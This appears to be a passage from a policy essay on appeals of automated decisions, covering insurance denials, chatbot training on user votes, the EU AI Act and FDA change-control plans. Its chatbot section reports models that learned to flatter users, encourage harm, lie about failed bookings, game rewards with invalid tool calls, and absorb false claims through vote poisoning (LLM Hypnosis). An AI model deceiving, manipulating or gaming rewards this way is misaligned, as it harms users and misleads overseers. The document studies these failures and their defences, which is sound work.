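A mystery applicant tests a procedure by going through it as an ordinary person would. For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2019) emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 public offices in the United States, using names that suggested either a white or a black sender. Offices answered 72% of the emails from apparently white senders, and the rate was almost four percentage points lower for apparently black senders. A regulator could have testers call insurers' helplines in English and Spanish, ask how to appeal, and compare the answers. Testing a full appeal is harder because it requires a medical record, so the regulator would need volunteers with real denials or test accounts that the insurer's staff can't recognise.

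Surveys can separate patients who accepted a denial from those who could not challenge it. The sample has to come from the insurer's list of denials, because the patients of interest did not complain. The survey should ask patients what care they got instead, who told them about the denial, and whether they knew they could appeal. Some patients will have died or be too ill to answer, and the denial may have harmed them most, so the monitor also needs to speak to relatives and doctors.

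Randomised notices can show what would change people's behaviour. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied 30,000 elderly people who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those who were not contacted enrolled, compared with 11% of those told that they probably qualified and 18% of those also offered help with the application. The people who enrolled because of the notices and offers of help were less poor and less sick than those who enrolled unprompted. The trial concerned benefits, not appeals, so the effects on appeals may be larger or smaller.

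A similar trial could narrow the range for unappealed denials. Suppose an insurer sends its usual notice to 20,000 randomly chosen denied patients and a clearer one to another 20,000. The usual notice leads to 2,300 appeals and 1,856 reversals, and the clearer one leads to 3,000 appeals and 2,206 reversals. The 700 extra appeals produce 350 extra reversals, so patients who appeal only because of the clearer notice win about 50% of the time, compared with 80.7% for those who appeal after the usual notice.

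With groups of this size, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. The calculation assumes that the new notice changes only whether people appeal. If the notice also prompts patients to attach better records, some of the extra reversals will be for people who would have appealed anyway. The calculation also doesn't cover patients who ignored both notices, so the insurer still needs a random audit of their denials.

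### Appeals drafted by AI

Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health use language models to draft appeal letters, so patients no longer have to find the insurer's criteria and write an argument themselves. The services can't help someone who never learned of the denial. There is little public evidence about who uses them. A success rate among their users would not show how much they help, since people with strong cases may be the most likely to use them.

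These tools can change the reversal rate even if insurers decide exactly as before. Suppose 1,000 denials lead to 115 appeals and 93 reversals, a reversal rate of 81%. If a drafting tool leads another 100 patients to appeal and half of them win, 50 more patients get their care, but the reversal rate drops to 67% (143 of 215). If the tool instead improves the letters of people who would have appealed anyway, the reversal rate rises and the appeal rate stays the same. A monitor should therefore record whether each appellant had help, and what kind.

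Insurers may automate their side too. Health Care Un-Covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, from an advocacy group critical of insurers, describes patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries for software that could write requests for coverage, decide them, appeal the denials and review the appeals. The filings do not show that anyone uses the software. If the software were used, the number of appeals would no longer indicate how many patients had overcome the barriers to filing one.

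### The first compulsory figures

A 2024 federal rule required insurers to publish their first figures on prior authorization, for 2025, by 31 March 2026. It applies to Medicare Advantage, Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers must publish the percentages of requests they approved and denied, the percentage of standard requests they approved after an appeal, and how long decisions took.

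KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026), published two days after the deadline, found that insurers did not post the figures in a consistent place on their websites. Some insurers spread them over several pages. The figures combined all services except prescription drugs and did not include reasons for denials.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (August 2026) covered 14 large insurers. In Medicare Advantage, the insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. They reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid plans and 43% in marketplace plans, where upheld denials don't automatically go to an independent reviewer. KFF could not find one large insurer's marketplace figures.

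As barrier monitoring, the rule covers only the first and last of the seven steps. Insurers may report percentages without the underlying counts, so they don't have to publish an appeal rate. An insurer that reports approving 0% of requests after appeal may have rejected every appeal or received none. Reversal rates for urgent appeals are optional, and most of the insurers left them out, although delay does the most harm in urgent cases.

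Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* lists 2,461 denials among 42,983 standard requests, 152 appeals and 147 approvals after appeal. These counts show that only about 6% of denials were appealed, so the 97% reversal rate comes from a small, self-selected sample. Without the counts, that rate could look alarming or generous, depending on the reader.

The figures also can't show which patients fare worse than others. In the inspector general's data for June 2024, insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of those from everyone else. An average over all services and patients would hide that gap. Another federal rule would have required Medicare Advantage plans to study how prior authorization affects people with certain social risk factors, starting with plan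 year 2025, but the government announced in June 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### Why 67% may not be a fall from 80.7%

The Medicare Advantage reversal rates for 2024 (80.7%) and 2025 (67%) are not directly comparable. The 2024 rate covers all Medicare Advantage insurers and counts partial reversals as successes. The 2025 rate covers standard requests at six large insurers, which have 69% of members. The rule did not specify which denominator insurers should use, and most of them did not use CMS's optional template.

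KFF also had to combine the insurers differently. For 2024 it could add up all the appeals, but for 2025 it had only percentages, so it weighted each insurer's percentage by its number of members. If one insurer reversed 9,000 of 10,000 appealed denials (90%) and another of equal size reversed 400 of 1,000 (40%), together they would have reversed 85% of appealed denials, but the average weighted by members would be 65%.

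Kaiser Permanente patients appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024, so the insurer's low reversal rate barely affected that year's total. The 2025 average weights Kaiser's rate by its membership.

The reversal rate also depends on which levels of appeal are counted. CMS guidance, apparently added in early 2026, told insurers to combine internal appeals with external reviews. If an insurer reverses 80 of 100 appealed denials and an independent reviewer reverses two of the other 20, the rate is 80% for the insurer's decisions alone and 68% (82 of 120) for decisions at both levels.

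The rate may still have really fallen. Kaiser's went from 51% to 40%, and Centene's from 95.5% to above 90%, although changed definitions could also explain those drops. The mix of cases may have shifted too, since major insurers said they had cut 11% of prior authorizations by April 2026, according to Healthcare Dive. A proper comparison would require the 2025 counts for the same types of request, levels of appeal and insurers as in 2024.

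### What the April 2026 proposal would add

In April 2026 CMS proposed that insurers publish counts as well as percentages, include urgent appeals, and report requests that remain denied after an appeal. It also proposed separate figures for drugs, which insurers would first publish in 2028. The rule would standardise the denominators insurers use to calculate these percentages. In September CMS still described it as a proposal.

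If the rule takes effect, anyone could estimate each insurer's appeal rate by adding the successful and failed appeals and dividing by the number of denials. That would add the fifth step to the public record. The notice, the patient's knowledge of her rights and her ability to file would remain unmeasured, and the rule would still not require figures for each type of service.

CMS made smaller changes in July 2026 when it updated its template. KFF reports that a page that visitors can't reach by ordinary navigation no longer counts as public, and that CMS now "expects" counts without requiring them. CMS also plans to collect data by service from Medicare Advantage insurers from 2027, but the results won't appear for several years. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* recommends that CMS go further and regularly collect a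 record of every request, with the type of service and the contractor that handled it. CMS has neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers that lose too many appeals. An insurer could avoid the penalty by making fewer wrongful denials, but also by rejecting more appeals or making it harder for patients with good cases to file them. In Medicare Advantage, the independent reviewer limits insurers' ability to avoid the penalty by rejecting more appeals. Only monitoring the barriers to filing would reveal whether insurers were making it harder to appeal.

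More detailed figures can help regulators decide where to end prior authorization, as Massachusetts shows. In 2025 the state required insurers in its private market to report counts for each category of service, including drugs. It then banned prior authorization for a range of services from in-network providers, including some that were often requested and nearly always approved, such as physiotherapy and scans for people with cancer.

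## Chatbots trained on their users' votes

A chatbot user who dislikes an answer can press a thumbs-down button in a second, while appealing an insurance denial can take a patient hours. The vote is not a contestation event, because the user gives no grounds, nobody reviews the vote, and no new decision follows. It can still change the system more directly than an appeal does, because some developers use votes directly in training. Their experience shows what happens when a system learns from objections that nobody has reviewed.

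Users can mislead a developer unintentionally by voting for answers that are pleasant but wrong. They can also do it deliberately, which is called feedback poisoning.

### From a heart emoji to a training signal

A developer can train a chatbot on votes by building a second model, called a reward model, that predicts how users will react to an answer. The chatbot writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that people can attach to its chatbot's messages.

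Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart. The team built a training set of a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, so that the reward model would have enough of them to learn from. Messages without a heart counted as negative examples, although many readers probably liked the answer and didn't bother to react. Hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly.

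The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version received. Han and colleagues then trained three new versions that differed only in the weight they gave to predicted hearts. In a live test, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%.

The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the team trained it too strongly to earn hearts, it began repeating phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people give hearts when they say goodbye. The reward model also gave lower scores to proper refusals, since users seldom reward a chatbot for saying no. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data barely helped, so the team left adversarial feedback in and relied on a separate safety score to counteract it.

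### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's fullest account of an update that went wrong. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI already trained GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it newer data.

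Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI had run its standard evaluations, which looked good, and tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. Those signals were weak evidence, because they came partly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and a model trained to win votes will tend to do well in a test that counts them.

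*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that trial users preferred a version of ChatGPT and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial results.

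The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

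OpenAI's explanations differ slightly. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It later attributed the problem to several changes and called this an early assessment. Neither account gives results for a version trained without the votes, so they don't show how much of the problem the votes caused. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

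The rollback did not remove all of the sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was one of the updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI did not want to go back further because the restored version was better than older ones at mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to change how it releases models. Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even if users liked the model. The company would add tests for sycophancy to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try updates early. It would also put more emphasis on long-term satisfaction when it collected feedback.

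In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI therefore still had a commercial reason to give people answers they enjoyed.

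### An experiment with simulated users

Five months before the ChatGPT update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of training a chatbot on its users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and they repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

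They tried four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy.** Users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users could not see the error. The model learned to say that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave better ratings later if they had enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
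- **Politics.** Users revealed their opinions in their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It could develop even when most users did not reward it. In a version of the therapy test, harmful answers could win approval from only 2% of users, and background details distinguished these users from the rest. The model learned to encourage harm in conversations with them while giving the others suitable advice.

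This pattern is hard to find by checking conversations at random. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of containing none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and no change when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They then had another language model review conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. That often helped, but in the booking test the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer people away from booking, which was harder for the reviewing model to recognise.

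The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setup unrealistic. Real people might punish bad advice more often than the simulated ones did. The booking result depends less on unusual users, because users can't mark down an error they can't see. A human reviewer with access to the tool's log would have found the error at once.

### How much of the flattery comes from votes

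Later work with real votes supports part of this picture. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, take over her moral judgements or lead her to act against her values, and found that these got a higher share of thumbs-up votes than average.

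The votes differed when a conversation showed signs that the harm had already occurred. People who had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it gave below-average ratings. People who had come to believe something false gave above-average ratings, probably because they did not know it was false. Votes are weaker than appeals in this respect, because a refused borrower knows what happened to her before she appeals, while a chatbot user often votes before acting on the chatbot's advice.

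The study is limited because people chose whether to vote, each vote applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the share of harmful ones, so this method neither reproduced the users' apparent preference nor corrected it.

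In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of chatbot answers in three collections of human judgements to see whether people prefer to be agreed with. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote between two models, they preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest, the two were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable, because the user was right.

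When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap in Chatbot Arena was much wider, at 23.4 percentage points. In data collected from paid annotators in five countries, the gap for such claims was slightly negative. A chatbot can therefore learn opposite lessons from the same claim, depending on who votes and what the developer asks them to judge.

Other research suggests that preferences contribute less to sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of small open models. Models first learn to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to favour the answers that people prefer. Before the last stage, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage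 points on average.

These models learned from published sets of preferred and rejected answers, so the study does not test what happens when a company adds live votes to the training of a model that millions of people use. But it suggests that a chatbot would still be sycophantic if its developer ignored users' votes.

Live feedback is probably more reliable when users can check the result before they react. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor trains a coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

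The coding model still found ways to score well without doing better work. Cursor had been leaving out cases where the model made an invalid tool request, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. The model also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it had not written. Cursor fixed that by changing how it calculated the reward.

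### Planting a false claim with votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by an ordinary user who, unlike the users discussed so far, votes dishonestly. The attacker can write prompts and vote on answers, but can't edit the answers or access the training data. They write prompts that make the model state a falsehood some of the time, then vote to reward the answers that state it. If the developer later trains the model on those votes, it can repeat the falsehood in conversations with other people.

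The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and a second model of the same size served as a check. In the main test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples (10%) were poisoned. Hillel and colleagues compared this attack with one by an attacker who could write false examples directly into the training data.

| What the attacker planted | Attacker's access | Poisoned choices in two-option questions | Poisoned open-ended answers |
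|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about imaginary things | Training data | 97% | 93% |
| Facts about imaginary things | Prompts and votes | 51% to 65% | Little effect |
| False financial news | Prompts and votes | 80.7% | Little effect |
| Insecure computer code | Prompts and votes | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false facts 5% of the time and the false financial news 34% of the time. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the lowest result for the imaginary facts means the model had lost its preference for the right answer but had not firmly adopted the wrong one.

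The attacks barely changed the model's general ability. On a short test covering many subjects, it scored 63.2% before the direct attack, 62.9% after it, and about 60% after the attack with votes. A developer who checked only general ability would have seen nothing alarming.

The open-ended results matter more for everyday use, and they were weaker. When people asked a question without listing possible answers, the model usually answered as it had before the training. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, probably because the model could already write it and the votes only made it do so more often. With a second standard training method, the effects were much smaller, at about 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open-ended ones.

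Hillel and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The researchers did not test whether 100 would matter among the millions of votes that a commercial chatbot might collect. They used small, open models and did not include the filters that a commercial developer may use.

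Honest users rarely vote, which gives a determined attacker one advantage. At Meta's rate of one heart per 1,000 messages, an attacker who gave hearts to 200 answers would match the number honest users give across 200,000 messages.

Attackers were manipulating feedback well before chatbots. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that someone who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a learning spam filter useless. An attacker could also stop a victim from receiving particular emails. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reported real attacks on Gmail, in which advanced groups of spammers marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" so that the filter would let similar messages through. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

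### What the defences cost honest users

Bursztein recommends limiting how much any person or internet address can contribute to the training data. One way is to give each further vote from a user less weight. For example, the first vote could count fully, the second half, the third a third, and so on. Then 200 votes from one account would count as about 5.9 votes. But if an attacker spread them evenly over 40 accounts, they would count as about 91, and with 200 accounts they would count in full. Criminals sell accounts and internet addresses for this kind of purpose.

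The same rule reduces the influence of a nurse who uses a chatbot all day and votes down the same dosage error 200 times. A limit on votes from each internet address would affect people who share a connection at a library or hostel.

An operator can instead weight votes by track record. Reviewers check a sample of each person's past votes, and the system gives more weight to people whose votes were usually right. New users start with little influence, even those who join because they have just encountered a serious fault. A patient attacker can also gain influence by voting honestly for months, then start to lie.

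Comparing each voter with the majority is easier, but it would penalise people who are right when most others are wrong. For example, a kidney specialist who marks down a popular but dangerous answer about diet would look unreliable. The European rule that makes platforms suspend people who keep filing unfounded complaints is stricter, but it at least requires someone to judge the complaints.

A delay before training gives the operator time to review votes. Bursztein advises against letting feedback trigger a penalty directly, and wants operators to check that the feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence. If a chatbot received a million votes a week and a reviewer could check 30 an hour, checking them all would take about 950 reviewers working 35 hours each. The operator would have to review a sample or look mainly at the votes that would change the model most. Honest users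 would wait longer for corrections, and strangers might read their private conversations. At Cursor's pace of five hours per version, people could check very few cases.

Bursztein also recommends a fixed test set, which he calls a golden dataset, of normal cases and known attacks that a new model must handle correctly before release. The operator can also run the old and new models on the same traffic and examine where they differ. A fixed set only catches faults that somebody thought to include. OpenAI had many tests but none for sycophancy, and a test of general knowledge would have missed the false claims in *LLM Hypnosis*. A fixed set can also block a change that honest users are right to want. If the set lists a newsletter as spam, a filter that has learned from subscribers to deliver it will fail.

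If a bad model gets through, an operator that kept a copy of the previous one can restore it. A rollback is quick and does not require anyone to identify the attacker. But it also removes everything the model learned from honest feedback since that version, so people who reported real errors may see them again. The operator should therefore keep the honest votes and use them in the next round of training.

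In a few simple cases, mathematicians can calculate an upper limit on the long-run harm that an attacker could do with false reports. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) do this for any attacker who watches the system learn and adapts in response. They assume that each report has a fixed chance of being false and that false reports must stay within a set range. So far they have calculated this limit for estimating an average and for simple linear classifiers, which are far less complex than a chatbot.

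Their simplest example is a system that updates an estimate θ after each report z:

new θ = (1 − η − ησ)θ + ηz

Here η sets how fast the system learns, and σ sets how strongly it pulls the estimate towards zero as a precaution. Over time, the estimate settles around the average report divided by 1 + σ.

Suppose that honest reports average 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that 10% of reports are false. The most damaging attack is to report 1 every time. With σ at zero, this raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.28. With σ at 0.25, the estimate under attack is 0.224, much closer to the honest average. But if there is no attacker, the same setting lowers the estimate from 0.2 to 0.16, so honest users lose a fifth of their influence. Bose and colleagues let the operator choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for protection.

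### When a real grievance looks like a campaign

To stop coordinated liars, an operator can look for sudden bursts of votes, similar wording, new accounts and people who know each other, but a real grievance can produce all of these. ChatGPT's users complained about the same thing within hours of the April update. A filter that discarded sudden waves of similar feedback would have removed the clearest evidence that the trial results were misleading. Precautions against coordinated appeals over Meta's banked images would also have risked discarding real grievances.

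Bursztein describes a group from the online forum 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings to push down the ranking of CNN's app. If an update made an app unusable for blind people and a charity asked its members to leave one-star ratings, the app store would see a similar pattern. A filter that deleted the 4chan group's ratings would probably delete the charity members' ratings too.

Small groups are especially likely to lose influence when an operator merges similar votes from the same day. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for a benefit when people ask in a minority language. A local radio station reports the error, and 300 listeners mark the answer down that afternoon. Merging would reduce their votes to one. Another 300 people who dislike the chatbot's tone would keep their full influence because they vote at different times about different answers.

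A sudden burst of votes is a better reason to start a review than to discard the votes. The operator can keep them out of training while someone looks up the deadline. Whether the deadline is correct doesn't depend on how many people complained or who organised them. Sycophancy is harder to check because it requires judgement. OpenAI had testers who could judge it, but the company gave more weight to the votes.

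Asking voters for a short reason would make a vote more like an appeal and help reviewers tell individual grievances from organized campaigns. But it would also bring back some of the barriers to appealing, so fewer people would respond. Those who gave up might include the listeners who had trouble writing in the operator's language.

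## European and American rules for systems that change after release

A chatbot company can retrain its model on users' votes and release the new version the same week, but the maker of software that reads medical scans usually can't, because a regulator has authorised a particular version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A maker that retrains its software on doctors' corrections may therefore need permission again.

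European law creates a similar problem for many other systems, including those that assess loan applicants. In both Europe and the United States, a developer can now describe planned changes in advance, so that one assessment covers both the system and those changes.

### When a European system counts as new

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that assesses creditworthiness or screens job applicants, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data and human oversight. Providers of credit-scoring systems do this check themselves.

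Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" (European Commission, *Article 43*). Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified in advance and documented are exempt.

Suppose a software company supplied the loan model that refused the woman with the paid-off car loan. Retraining the model would modify it, but correcting her credit record would not. The company might state in its documents that it will retrain the model every quarter on reversals that have been checked, and release a new version only if defaults stay below 4% and no group suffers more wrongful refusals. A version within those limits would not need a new assessment. If the documents did not mention retraining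 and the new version was less accurate for some applicants, the company would probably need a new assessment. A bank that substantially modifies a model it bought takes on the provider's duties, so it has a reason to avoid such changes.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A plan to "retrain when necessary" would exempt almost any change, while one that listed every change exactly could not cover undiscovered faults, the kind that challenges often reveal.

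Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For the hypothetical lender, random audits and exploratory loans would be reasonable precautions.

It is less clear whether Article 15(4) covers a model that staff retrain every quarter. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Scheduled retraining can create the same feedback loop without meeting that description.

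The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, now lets organisations that use AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. A lender could use such data to check whether retraining on appeals had harmed an ethnic group that rarely appeals, though the new permission does not require it to do so.

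### From a won appeal to the model

The right to contest a decision and the duty to monitor a system are in separate provisions, which often bind different organisations. The AI Act calls an organisation that uses a system, such as a bank, the system's deployer.

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The organisation responsible for the decision | Provide human intervention, hear the person's view and let her contest certain fully automated decisions |
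| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of certain harmful decisions |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer | Monitor the system in use and inform the provider where relevant |
| AI Act, Article 72 | The provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |
| AI Act, Article 20 | The provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not comply |

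None of these provisions explicitly requires anyone to change the model after a successful challenge, or even to tell the provider about it. A challenge could still lead to a change indirectly. If the bank treated its reversals as relevant and reported them, and the provider analysed them and concluded that the model no longer met the accuracy requirement, Article 20 would require a correction. But the bank might regard a dozen reversals as ordinary disagreements and report nothing. If 40 banks used the same model and each reversed 12 refusals because of the same fault, the provider might not know about any of the 480 reversals.

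Under Recital 155, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the purpose of monitoring is to ensure that providers can take experience of a system's use into account. This supports learning from appeals but does not require it. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. It could use the template to ask deployers to send providers the number of challenges and reversals, sorted by ground. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to publish counts of reversals, though not by ground.

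The individual rights also leave gaps. Article 22(3) covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 also covers decisions that people make using a high-risk system's output, but it gives a right only to an explanation, not to contest the decision. If a loan officer seriously considered a model's score before refusing a loan, the applicant could learn how the score affected the decision, but neither article would give her a right to challenge it. She could complain under Article 85 to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The authority would take her complaint into account in its supervision, but would not have to order a change to the model.

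Article 86 does not apply to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. If such a device misread a patient's scan, the patient would have to rely on other law.

### New deadlines and an exemption for unchanged systems

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

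The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones only three sections of the Act. Articles 72 and 86 are outside those sections, so they formally applied from August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so the two articles will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

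The high-risk rules cover systems released before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Suppose a private lender released a model in November 2027 and later learned from appeals that it treated some applicants wrongly. The rules would not apply unless the lender significantly redesigned the model to fix the error, in which case it would have to comply with all of them. The exemption gives lenders an incentive to keep an old model or make only minor repairs. The strength of that incentive depends on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

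### The FDA's change-control plan

In December 2022 Congress let medical device makers include a predetermined change control plan when they apply for authorisation. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes, with the performance it expects from each, and says whether people or software will make them.
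- **Modification protocol.** This covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The maker must set the pass marks in advance.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, and considers how the changes might affect one another.

The current edition, which the FDA issued in August 2025, has the same three parts. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or new uses. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but suggests that makers set clear limits on them. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan will probably need a new authorisation and may face legal action.

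### Learning from overrides of an X-ray tool

One of the FDA's examples is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and flags likely cases for a radiologist to read first. The software in the FDA's example does not learn from overrides, but a plan could include such learning. The following numbers are invented.

In one quarter, radiologists override the tool 600 times. For each override, the hospital records the X-ray, the tool's answer and the radiologist's reason. Three other radiologists then read the images without seeing either earlier answer. They agree with 480 overrides, side with the tool in 80 cases and cannot settle the other 40. The maker then trains the tool on the panel's answers for only the 560 settled cases.

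Overrides cannot reveal mistakes that the tool and the radiologist both made, so the panel also reads 1,000 random X-rays that nobody overrode. The FDA asks makers whether errors in their reference answers are likely to coincide with the device's errors. These errors could coincide if the panel could see the tool's answers and had learned to trust them. The FDA also asks how makers will stop anyone from maliciously adding or deleting data, which would protect against feedback poisoning.

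The maker tests each new version on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data:

| Test | Current version | Pass mark | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced tubes found | 88% | 91% | 93% | 92% |
| Correctly placed tubes left unflagged | 90% | 89% | 91% | 90% |
| Misplaced tubes found on bedside X-rays | 86% | 85% | 80% | 87% |

The first candidate is better overall but fails the bedside test, so the maker records the failure and does not release it. Night staff in intensive care rarely had time to log overrides, which left few bedside X-rays in the training data. The plan lets the maker collect more images from settings like this. The second candidate, trained with them, passes when tested on fresh images. The maker then releases it, updates the label, tells the hospitals what has changed and keeps the old version in case it needs to switch back.

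Fresh images matter because a maker that keeps testing candidates will eventually have one pass by luck. If a candidate that is no better than the current version has a 2.5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of ten such candidates passes is about 22%.

The plan does not cover every change that complaints might suggest. If many radiologists complained that the tool did not check for collapsed lungs, the maker would need a new authorisation to add that function. It would probably also need one to replace the panel of three with a single radiologist, because the plan specified how to determine the right answer.

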